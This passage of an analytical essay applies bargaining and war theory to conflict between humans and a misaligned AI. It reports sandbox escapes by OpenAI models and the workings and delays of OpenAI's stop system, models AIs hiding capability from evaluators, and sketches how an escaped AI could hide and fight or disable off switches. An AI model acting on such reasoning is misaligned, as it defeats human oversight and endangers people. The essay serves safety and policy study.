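| Data centres | Replace failed parts, maintain the cooling | Months to years |
| New chips | Run the factories, build and service the machines in them | Years, because existing chips keep working |
| Robots | Build and repair them, and do the jobs they can't | At once, for any new job that takes hands |

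Most of what humans could withhold would therefore hurt the AI slowly, and it could spend that time looking for substitutes. Losing electricity would hurt it quickly, but homes and hospitals use the same grid. People could cut power to a single data centre with little disruption to anyone else, but if the AI were running on computers all over a country, they would have to cut power to the whole country.

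Mohseni identifies two developments that would end the AI's need for people: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can build and run the whole supply chain for computing. The second looks further away. Factories already use more than four million industrial robots, but most of them repeat fixed movements in spaces that engineers have arranged for them. People still have to do jobs like finding a leaking pipe under a floor. Robots would also have to do all the work in the supply chain, because if they did 99 percent of the work of making chips, the people who did the last 1 percent could still stop production by refusing to work.

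That might never happen, because new jobs for humans could keep replacing old ones, as they have since the industrial revolution. But workers don't always find a new role. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. He recommends that governments track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, as well as how capable the AI is. This seems sensible, since the tests that companies run on new models measure what a model can do and provide little information about how long it could keep working without humans.

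### How people's work gives them influence

People's work also protects them in peacetime. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they can't function without human labour and thinking. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but much of that influence depends on work too. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has a wage to pay them with. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

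If AI did nearly all of this work more cheaply, money would flow to whoever owned the AI systems, and a strike would threaten nobody. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or represented. It might not need their obedience either, since a government with robot soldiers doesn't have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest regimes of the past relied on people, which left people some influence and meant that a regime would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. AI could allow a regime to survive without meeting those needs.

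No AI would have to seek power for this to happen. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that let their AI systems act freely. People would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make employers more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even as the economy grows.

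Humans might therefore lose their leverage before any fighting began. Because each step was profitable, they would have gradually handed the jobs that made them hard to replace to AI systems whose aims nobody had tested in a conflict.

The argument probably overstates how closely influence follows work. Children and pensioners do little paid work, and democracies spend heavily on both. Norway's government has been funded partly by oil for decades without neglecting its citizens. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, especially where people can vote. Still, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and oil never replaced Norwegian workers in other industries. Institutions would face a much harder test if almost nobody's work mattered.

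The process might also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they combine steady human decline with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is not guaranteed. If most people lost their incomes, they might stop buying the products that pay for new data centres, or vote to close the centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against such a reaction. They may be right, but the outcome would then depend on an ordinary political fight, which people could win if they started early enough.

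### Switching off an AI at its maker's premises

Humans' other source of leverage is their ability to damage an AI, and the simplest way to do that is to turn it off. This is easiest while the AI still runs on its maker's computers. In November 2026, the company OpenAI published an account of how it would do this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, during research the company relies on sandboxes, which are sealed environments that limit what a model can reach. If a model gets out of one, staff can use a central system to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that system, which connects all the jobs on the company's research computers in which a model is producing output. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If it breaks down, the output stops too, so a model could not get free just by crashing the system.

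日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that jobs do not stop immediately because the computers that check whether a job still has permission to run store the answer for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

People may take much longer to respond than the switch does. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was practising search tasks found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job about two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports. If staff spent most of that time working out what had happened, a faster switch would have made little difference. At a thousand times human speed, 35 seconds would feel like almost ten hours,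 and two and a half hours like more than three months.

OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and adding two independent barriers to the network. Few companies have published anything as specific, and the September case suggests that the monitoring works on a model that isn't trying very hard to hide. But the switch works only on OpenAI's own research computers. In July, during a cybersecurity test, one of the company's models had already escaped its isolation and broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. A halt would end such an attack only if the model was still running at OpenAI, and if it had copied its weights to an outside server, the copy would keep running.

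### Fighting an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what could be done about such copies once they were everywhere. Michael Vermeer is a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that became known for its work on nuclear strategy. He looked for global measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He also assumed that the AI could survive without human maintainers, so θ would already be close to 1 and humans' only leverage would be the damage they could do.

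The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much damage this would do, because walls weaken the pulse and many devices have some protection against voltage surges. Large data centres, the main targets, might be among the best shielded. Power lines are more vulnerable, so the attack could leave people without electricity while an AI with shielded robots or backup copies recovered. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

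A less destructive option would be to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. However, engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of any part, so it has no central switch. The United States could try to take over the companies that carry most of the world's traffic, but many of them are abroad. It would have more success with the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in America. But that system exists for human convenience, and an AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean sending thousands of people to hundreds of sites around the world, and private cables and satellites would still carry some traffic.

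Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. Humans would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and much of industry would be in serious trouble.

The third option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply across the world's computers and use up the processing power the AI needed. He also describes a hunter-killer AI that would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal from machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. But the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under human control may also make it lose. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options,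 although nobody has built them.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. These discouraging findings apply to the hardest case, because the study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres and assumes no help from allies. Governments that had agreed in advance who would disconnect what could act sooner and do much less harm to their own people. Some preparation has begun. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

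Better defences would also help by making it harder for an AI to take over computers and machinery. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence would also protect people from one that faithfully served a hostile state or a power-hungry company. Off switches and sandboxes at an AI company offer no such protection, because the people who control them might be the attackers.

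### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Vermeer also led a 2025 RAND study on whether AI could cause human extinction, which he summarises in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change, asking only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

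The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild, which supported the hypothesis. Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but an AI could make the planet uninhabitable if it arranged to produce enormous quantities of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and nobody stopped it.

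The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without human support after society began to collapse.

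The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. People could deny an AI the last three by guarding dangerous factories, refusing to help, or keeping machines dependent on human maintenance. Vermeer also recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases, all of which would be worth doing even if AI turned out to be harmless.

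Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the study looks at the wrong stage of the conflict. Once an AI had taken control, it could set some people against others, as many human governments have done in genocides, and take as long as it liked to kill everyone, so it would not need a single overwhelming blow. The objection is convincing for an AI that has already won, but Vermeer's four conditions are more useful as a guide to stopping one that hasn't. They also set a very high bar for victory, since an AI could defeat humanity completely while leaving millions of people alive.

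### When weaker sides win wars

People who expect humans to hold out against a stronger AI sometimes point to Vietnam or Afghanistan, where poorly equipped fighters outlasted superpowers. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined about two hundred conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces combined. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of them. Its success rate rose from about 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 55 percent after 1950.

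One explanation is that the stronger side usually has less to lose. Andrew Mack proposed this in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). The Vietnamese communists were fighting for control of their country, while the United States could lose the war and remain a superpower. As the war dragged on, American voters and soldiers came to think it wasn't worth fighting.

Arreguín-Toft thought this was incomplete, because leaders of powerful states often convince themselves that a small war is vital. He put more weight on strategy. Armies can fight directly, by trying to destroy the enemy's forces, or indirectly, by wearing down the enemy's will, as guerrillas do. When both sides fought the same way, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When one fought directly and the other indirectly, the weaker side won more than 60 percent of the time. A guerrilla army that avoids battle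 prolongs the war, which gives the stronger side's public time to lose patience.

Neither explanation gives humans much reason for hope against an AI. A misaligned AI that expected humans to delete it would be fighting for its survival. It would have no voters to answer to and no grieving families at home, and it could replace a destroyed copy using some computing power. The United States could also end its war by leaving, but an AI that shared a planet with people trying to destroy it would have nowhere to go. A truce that left the AI intact would hardly count as a human victory if the AI could use the time to grow stronger.

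Guerrillas also need places to hide and civilians who will feed them. Arreguín-Toft found that stronger sides could sometimes defeat them by attacking those civilians. The British won the South African War of 1899 to 1902 after burning Boer farms and holding Boer families in camps, where many thousands died. An AI without scruples could do the same or worse, and it might be much better at finding people in hiding. Its need for human workers to keep its power stations running could restrain it, but only for as long as it needed them.

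The advice to avoid the kind of fight that favours the opponent still applies. Humans would probably lose a contest of hacking, or any battle that was over in minutes. They would do better if they could make the conflict depend on physical things that are slow to repair, in many places at once. People are also much harder to find than the data centres an AI runs on, at least while it relies on a few large ones.

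But Arreguín-Toft's figures could just as easily favour the AI. By his measure, an AI that had just escaped would be the weaker side, because it would own almost nothing and would face governments with armies and control of the electricity supply. It could fight like a guerrilla, hiding among millions of ordinary computers and avoiding any open clash until it was ready. Its opponents would at first have the limited stake that Mack described, because a company that found a strange program on its servers might treat it as a nuisance rather than an attack. The figures may also understate the danger of being weak, since they leave out the many weak states that gave in without fighting.

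### Who would hold the leverage

So far we have assumed that all humans act together, which is a large assumption because an AI would not need everyone's help. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, none of those groups has any leverage, however badly the AI needs what they sell.

If two countries could each supply all the electricity an AI uses, the first might demand a tenth of the AI's output in return. The second would rather have a twentieth than nothing, so it would ask for less, and the first would then go lower still. They would keep undercutting each other until neither got more than it would have had with no deal. The AI would still need electricity, but it wouldn't depend on either country to supply it. Strikes fail for the same reason when the employer can hire someone else.

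The suppliers could escape this by agreeing to sell only as a group. Such an alliance is hard to maintain, because the first member to sell separately can get a generous deal from the AI before the others follow. Holding out is easier with very few suppliers, and easiest when a single supplier controls something nobody else can provide, which Mohseni calls a chokepoint.

Advanced chips are the obvious example, since few companies can make them or the machines used to produce them. Controlling chips therefore gives humans leverage over AI, and governments would probably rely on it to enforce any agreement to slow AI development. But this leverage protects the people who hold it more than everyone else. In Mohseni's worked example, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than before AI existed until the AI is almost fully independent. Everyone else loses that protection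 much earlier, and then depends on the AI caring about them a great deal.

The rest of humanity would also depend on how the small group behaved. Its members might use their position to demand good terms for everyone, or they might accept an offer that made them rich and left other people with nothing. Mohseni calls this "the alignment question, asked of people". It would apply to the owners and staff of a few companies, and to the governments that can give those companies orders. Most people on Earth would have nothing to sell that the AI could not buy from someone else.

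## Why the two sides might fail to reach a settlement

Even an AI that expected to beat humanity would suffer losses in a war. The fighting would wreck some of the data centres and power lines it ran on, and kill some of the people who kept them working. Humans would lose far more. Both sides would do better to agree on a settlement that reflected how a war would probably end than to fight one.

States are in the same position, yet they keep going to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that most explanations of this don't address the central question. An explanation has to show not only that a government expected to gain more from a war than it would lose, but also why it couldn't have got as much by negotiating, which would have spared both sides the losses of fighting.

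### Why there is nearly always a deal to be had

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Neither will accept less than that, but both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the same idea in terms of shares, and Goldstein applies it to AI. Let the disputed resources add up to 1. The AI wins a war with probability w, the war destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. Fighting is then worth w(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − w)(1 − d) to humans, and each side will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. The bargaining range therefore consists of the settlements that give the AI between w(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − w)(1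 − d). (The online draft of Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − w)(1 − d), which is what humans would get by fighting.) The width of this range is d, because a settlement saves the resources that a war would destroy.

| Chance that the AI wins (w) | Share that war destroys (d) | AI's share in a settlement | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40 to 60 percent | 40 to 60 percent |
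| 0.99 | 0.01 | 98 to 99 percent | 1 to 2 percent |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 to 100 percent | 0 to 20 percent |

Both sides have a lot to gain from peace when they are evenly matched and war is destructive. If the AI is almost sure to win with few losses, a peaceful settlement still exists, but it is worth little to humans. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it could get if the talks failed, and Mohseni points out that this may be much less than it had before the two sides met.

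The last row of the table is more encouraging. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) explains that even a side certain to lose has some bargaining power, because it can impose losses on the winner. If humans were certain to lose but could ensure that a war destroyed a fifth of what the AI wanted, the AI would gain by letting them keep something. How much they kept would depend on how well they bargained.

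AI systems own nothing today, so in this model an AI has reason to be dissatisfied as soon as it has any real chance of winning. With w at 0.05 and d at 0.2, fighting is worth 0.04 to it, which is more than the zero it has now. This need not lead to war, because Slantchev shows that two sides can never both prefer war to the same division. One of them can therefore always give up enough to satisfy the other without doing worse than it would by fighting. Humans could offer this AI 5 percent and keep 95 percent, whereas fighting would leave them with 76 percent on average.

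Some things are hard to divide, though. Fearon mentions the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could have taken turns as king, but nobody would have accepted that. An AI that had no use for partial control might pose the same problem. Powell replies that the two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses have allocated construction contracts by lottery. But the loser could still start a war, so the two sides would also need a way to enforce the result.

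### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are optimistic about winning. In Fearon's example, if each person is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. No deal is possible if the AI's estimate of w exceeds humans' estimate by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, that limit is 0.25. Suppose humans think the AI has a 20 percent chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance. Humans will concede at most 36 percent of the resources, while the AI will demand at least 48 percent.

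Two rational sides with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so Fearon asks why they don't share what they know. Each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to lie about it. A weak side wants to seem strong to get a better deal, and its opponent knows this and ignores what it says. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia could make its threat believable only by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and doing so made war more likely.

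A strong side may have reason to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better spies and knew how far its army had improved. It was willing to compromise, and might have got a deal if Russia had understood Japan's strength. But Russia would not have believed a mere announcement, and proof would have helped it prepare. Russia refused to make serious concessions and lost the war.

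An AI might be unable to prove its strength without losing some of it. If it knew how to shut down a country's electricity, it might want the government to know that, in the hope of getting concessions. But a demonstration would show engineers which weakness to repair, and a threat without a demonstration would sound like a bluff.

Goldstein thinks humans and AI would be especially likely to disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. Humans and AI also have no past wars with each other to learn from, as some countries do, and some familiar weapons would be useless against software. These difficulties might do no harm if they left both sides equally unsure, but Goldstein thinks the two may draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects many people to deny that software could be a serious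 opponent, in effect putting w at zero and seeing no reason to offer the AI anything.

Tests of what an AI can do and what it wants are unreliable even when the AI has no reason to interfere with them, and Mohseni proves that a rule of halting highly capable AIs would give them a reason. In his model, humans would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. An AI can pretend to be less capable, and evaluators catch the pretence with probability η. If the AI gains V by continuing, then it gains (1 − η)V on average by hiding its ability. As long as highly capable AIs would give up less than this to hide, and are not too common, all of them will hide. For example, if evaluators caught 30 percent of attempts, an AI would benefit from hiding unless it had to give up more than 70 percent of what it stood to gain.

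The result applies to aligned AIs as well as misaligned ones, since an AI that wants to help people also has a reason to avoid being halted. Concealment therefore doesn't prove bad intentions, and Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. He may underrate honesty, however. If its makers had succeeded in giving an AI a strong aversion to deception, it might reveal its abilities even though humans would then halt it. This would be of limited help, because the AIs that humans most need to identify are the ones without that aversion. By hiding its strength, a misaligned AI would also lower humans' estimate of w while leaving its own unchanged, which would make a deal less likely.

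Better information would not prevent every war. In the 1930s, Britain made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted. Powell argues that Britain went to war because it had become more confident about what he wanted and preferred fighting him to satisfying him, not because it was still unsure. Powell concludes that some wars must have a cause that would remain even if both sides knew everything about each other.

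### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

A commitment problem can prevent a settlement. Both sides prefer a deal to war, but one can't trust the other to keep it later. This often happens when one side is growing stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising side would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining side would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be unenforceable once the balance of power has changed. The declining side may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

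Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide this year and another next year. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.1 this year and will be 0.95 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of each year's resources, and the winner would keep the rest.

If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 units. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole unit this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from fighting, so it won't accept less, and humans will get at most 0.24. Peace therefore gives humans at most 1.24 units in total, so they do better by attacking even if the AI offers them the whole unit this year.

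This war would destroy 0.4 units, and the AI expects to get only 0.16 from it. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 1.6 units over the two years and the AI 0.4. To carry out that deal, the AI would have to give humans all of the first unit and then 0.6 of the second. But by next year the AI could expect 0.76 from a war, nearly twice the 0.4 the deal would leave it. It would then gain by breaking its promise, and humans can see that in advance.

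The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. The table below compares the two-year example with two three-year versions. As before, the first war decides all the remaining years.

| AI's chance of winning, year by year | What humans expect if they attack at once | The most they could get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.95 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 0.1, then 0.95, then 0.95 | 2.16 | 1.48 |
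| 0.1, then 0.5, then 0.95 | 2.16 | 2.20 |

The AI ends up equally strong in both three-year versions, but peace is possible only in the one where the sides are evenly matched in the middle year. If the AI fought that year, it could expect only 0.8 units over the remaining two years, so humans could still get 1.2 units from those years, plus the first year's full unit. A slower rise gives the AI more time to make concessions before it becomes strong enough to take them back.

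Powell gives a general condition for a single jump in power followed by an endless series of further rounds. If humans care enough about the future, they will attack whenever the rise in w, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a rise of just over 0.25 is enough. If it would destroy only 1 percent, a rise of just over 0.01 is enough, so the less a war would destroy, the smaller the shift that can provoke it. How much humans must care about the future depends on the size of the jump. Their patience, β, is the weight they give to each period relative to the one before. For a jump from 0.1 to 0.95 with d at 0.2, they would attack if β were above about 0.37, which would be true even of quite short-sighted people.

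Humans could attack an AI this weak without anything resembling a war, by ceasing to develop more capable systems. Mohseni models this choice. Humans can halt and keep the present arrangement, or let the AI become more capable and independent and then bargain with it again. They will halt if the later bargain would leave them worse off than they are now. Halting sometimes leaves both sides poorer than they could have been, because the more capable AI might have produced enough to give both of them more. In those cases, humans would have no reason to halt if the AI could commit now to a particular way of dividing the output later.

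An AI that cared enough about humans to want to leave them a good share would also solve the problem. Any other AI's promise would need enforcement, and Mohseni warns that the AI might eventually outthink whoever was enforcing it. He recommends building enforcement mechanisms while humans still have leverage, because a stronger AI would get terms more favorable to itself.

Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever holds it has an advantage in the next war, so giving up part of it invites further demands. Goldstein sees the same difficulty with an off switch. An AI that let humans install one would be weaker in every later dispute, and humans could demand more by threatening to switch it off. He also expects conflict over whether an AI may improve itself. Even a compromise that let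 it improve a little would make it a little stronger the next time the two sides bargained.

### How fast the balance might shift

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect w to rise quickly. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they can help build better AI. The third could produce the largest jumps, because each improvement might speed up the next. There is now some evidence about how much AI is already helping to build better AI.

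METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges considerable uncertainty about how to interpret their findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure, an index combining many test scores, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models.

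According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

Google DeepMind, another leading AI company, also credits AI with some of its recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. A company's remark about itself is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation, but it supports the same conclusion.

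However, faster progress on tests does not necessarily make w rise faster, because an AI's chance of winning a war also depends on its access to weapons, the number of people willing to help it and how long it could keep running without human workers. Robots and power stations take years to build, however fast software improves. That favours a gradual shift, which would leave more time for bargaining. The danger of a sudden jump is greatest if software alone could decide the war, for example by taking control of weapons that already exist.

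Humans may also find out about a shift late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other AI developers. Like the Japanese army in 1904, an AI company has good reasons for secrecy, but that secrecy gives governments a less accurate idea of how strong AI has become.

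### Limits on war that both sides would recognise

Goldstein's other cause of conflict concerns how far a war would spread once it had started. Enemies often limit their wars. When China and the United States fought in Korea in the early 1950s, they did not try to conquer each other's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on such limits without discussing them, by choosing a "focal point", an option so obvious that each expects the other to choose it too. For example, when people have to name the same positive number as a stranger without talking to them, most choose 1. A coastline can limit a war in much the same way, because the enemy will notice if an army stops there. If the army stopped in the middle of a plain, the enemy could not easily tell whether it had reached its limit or was only pausing.

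Goldstein models the problem as a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The table shows the payoffs he assigns, with the AI choosing a row and humans choosing a column.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1 each | AI 0.3, humans 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | AI 0, humans 0.3 | 0.4 each |

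Each side does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to escalate if it is confident that the other will hold back. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. With the payoffs assumed here, each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Otherwise it will fight a total war, and so will an opponent with the same doubts.

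Focal points could provide the confidence, but Goldstein thinks humans and AI would have few of them. Many limits on war work because each side has something similar to lose. A country that spares its enemy's cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own. An AI might have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Its data centres might also be in human cities, where any attack on them would kill people nearby.

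He may be too pessimistic about this. Modern AI systems learn from a great deal of human writing, so they would know where people expect a war to stop, and would probably choose the number 1 as well. The two sides would also share some interests. For instance, as long as both needed the same power stations, both would have a reason not to attack them.

A lack of focal points also does more to explain why a war would be terrible than why it would begin. The bargaining range is as wide as the share of resources that war would destroy. Two sides that expected a total war should therefore find it easier to agree on a settlement, as long as they could trust each other to keep it. Powell is sceptical about using games like the stag hunt to explain war in general. Such games have a good outcome and a bad one, and they explain little about war without a convincing account of why rational players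 would end up with the bad one.

### Are "humans" and "AI" single actors?

The bargaining model treats each side as a single decision-maker, which Fearon knew was a simplification. If a leader enjoys the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, war can be rational for the leader even if it is bad for the country. Slantchev adds that rulers who fear losing power may gamble on a war. Goldstein imagines governments blaming AI systems for unemployment and starting a conflict with them to distract people from problems at home, much as some scholars think Argentina's rulers did when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

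Divisions among humans could also prevent an attack that the model predicts. If AI is likely to become much stronger, humanity is the declining side, and halting AI development now would do far less harm than a war. But companies are speeding it up. Many of the people involved don't expect AI to become a threat, or think they can align it in time. Others may see the danger but expect a competitor to carry on if they stop. The profits go to particular firms and investors, while everyone shares the risk. A single actor weighing both the profits and the full risk might well decide to stop.

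The first war over AI might be between humans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any of them succeeds. A country that expected its rival to succeed first would have the same reason to attack preventively as humans facing a rising AI. The leading country's promise not to exploit its advantage would also be as hard to believe as an AI's.

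It is also unclear whether AIs would act together. Goldstein thinks they could organise themselves by voting online, pooling money in cryptocurrency and launching cyberattacks on AIs that broke the rules. He imagines them starting small, such as with a strike, and eventually setting up a police force and collecting taxes. They might not need a government, because AIs spread across a country could fight a guerrilla civil war against its human rulers. He thinks the model applies equally to one superintelligence, a group of identical copies and a coalition of different systems, because it depends more on the choices the two sides face than on how each is organised.

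A population of AIs might be organised enough to start a war and still have nobody who could commit all of them to a settlement. Guerrillas, for example, can do a lot of damage without a central command, but making peace requires someone who can get them to stop. Developers also replace their models often, sometimes within months, so an AI that made a promise might no longer be running when the time came to keep it, and its successor might have different goals. AIs would have as much reason to doubt human promises, because a company that promised never to delete an AI could go bankrupt, and a newly elected government might not keep its predecessor's promises.

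### Whether a much stronger AI would bargain at all

Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power and doubts that models like this apply to anything far stronger. Strictly speaking, though, the model applies however strong the AI is. As long as the stronger side would lose something by fighting, there is some deal that both sides would prefer to war, even if it gives the weaker side almost nothing.

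But the model wrongly assumes that keeping the peace uses no resources. Powell and Slantchev point out that states have to pay for armies every year to deter each other, and that a war can be worth fighting if it removes the threat for good. Suppose keeping the peace uses up a share m of the resources. Peace then leaves the two sides 1 − m to divide, while war leaves 1 − d. If m is larger than d, no settlement can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

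War between evenly matched sides is usually so destructive that peace is worth keeping even if it uses up a lot of resources. But an AI that could win almost without loss might prefer to fight even if peace used up very little. If defeating humans would destroy 1 percent of the resources and watching them for signs of rebellion would use up 2 percent, the AI would do better to fight. Humans would face the same calculation while they were still the stronger side. If they could delete an AI with little loss but would otherwise have to guard it indefinitely, they would gain nothing from a settlement unless its work was worth more than the guarding.

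## Why either side might strike first

Even a side that watches its opponent closely may fear an attack it won't notice in time. A company might delete an AI overnight, and an AI might disable the company's off switch just as quickly, so each side may have to decide whether to attack without knowing what the other has decided. They can then end up fighting even if both would prefer peace.

### A game in which attacking always pays

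Salib and Goldstein model this choice as a game between humans and a misaligned AI of moderate power. Each side either attacks the other or ignores it and pursues its own goals. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Humans could attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. Both sides would aim for permanent victory, because an opponent that survives can regroup. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being switched off would face reprisals from many more people.

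| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI expects humans to hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back. If it expects them to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is therefore the better choice whatever humans do, and humans can reason the same way. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

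The exact numbers don't matter, only their order, which depends on four assumptions:

1. Winning is valuable, because the winner can use resources that the loser would have used.
2. Attacking is costly. It uses up weapons, damages the resources in dispute and may provoke a counterattack that destroys the attacker.
3. Offence beats defence, so it is better to attack than to be attacked and have to defend.
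4. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. In the table, a one-sided attack destroys a sixth of the 6,000 available in peace, while a war destroys two-thirds.

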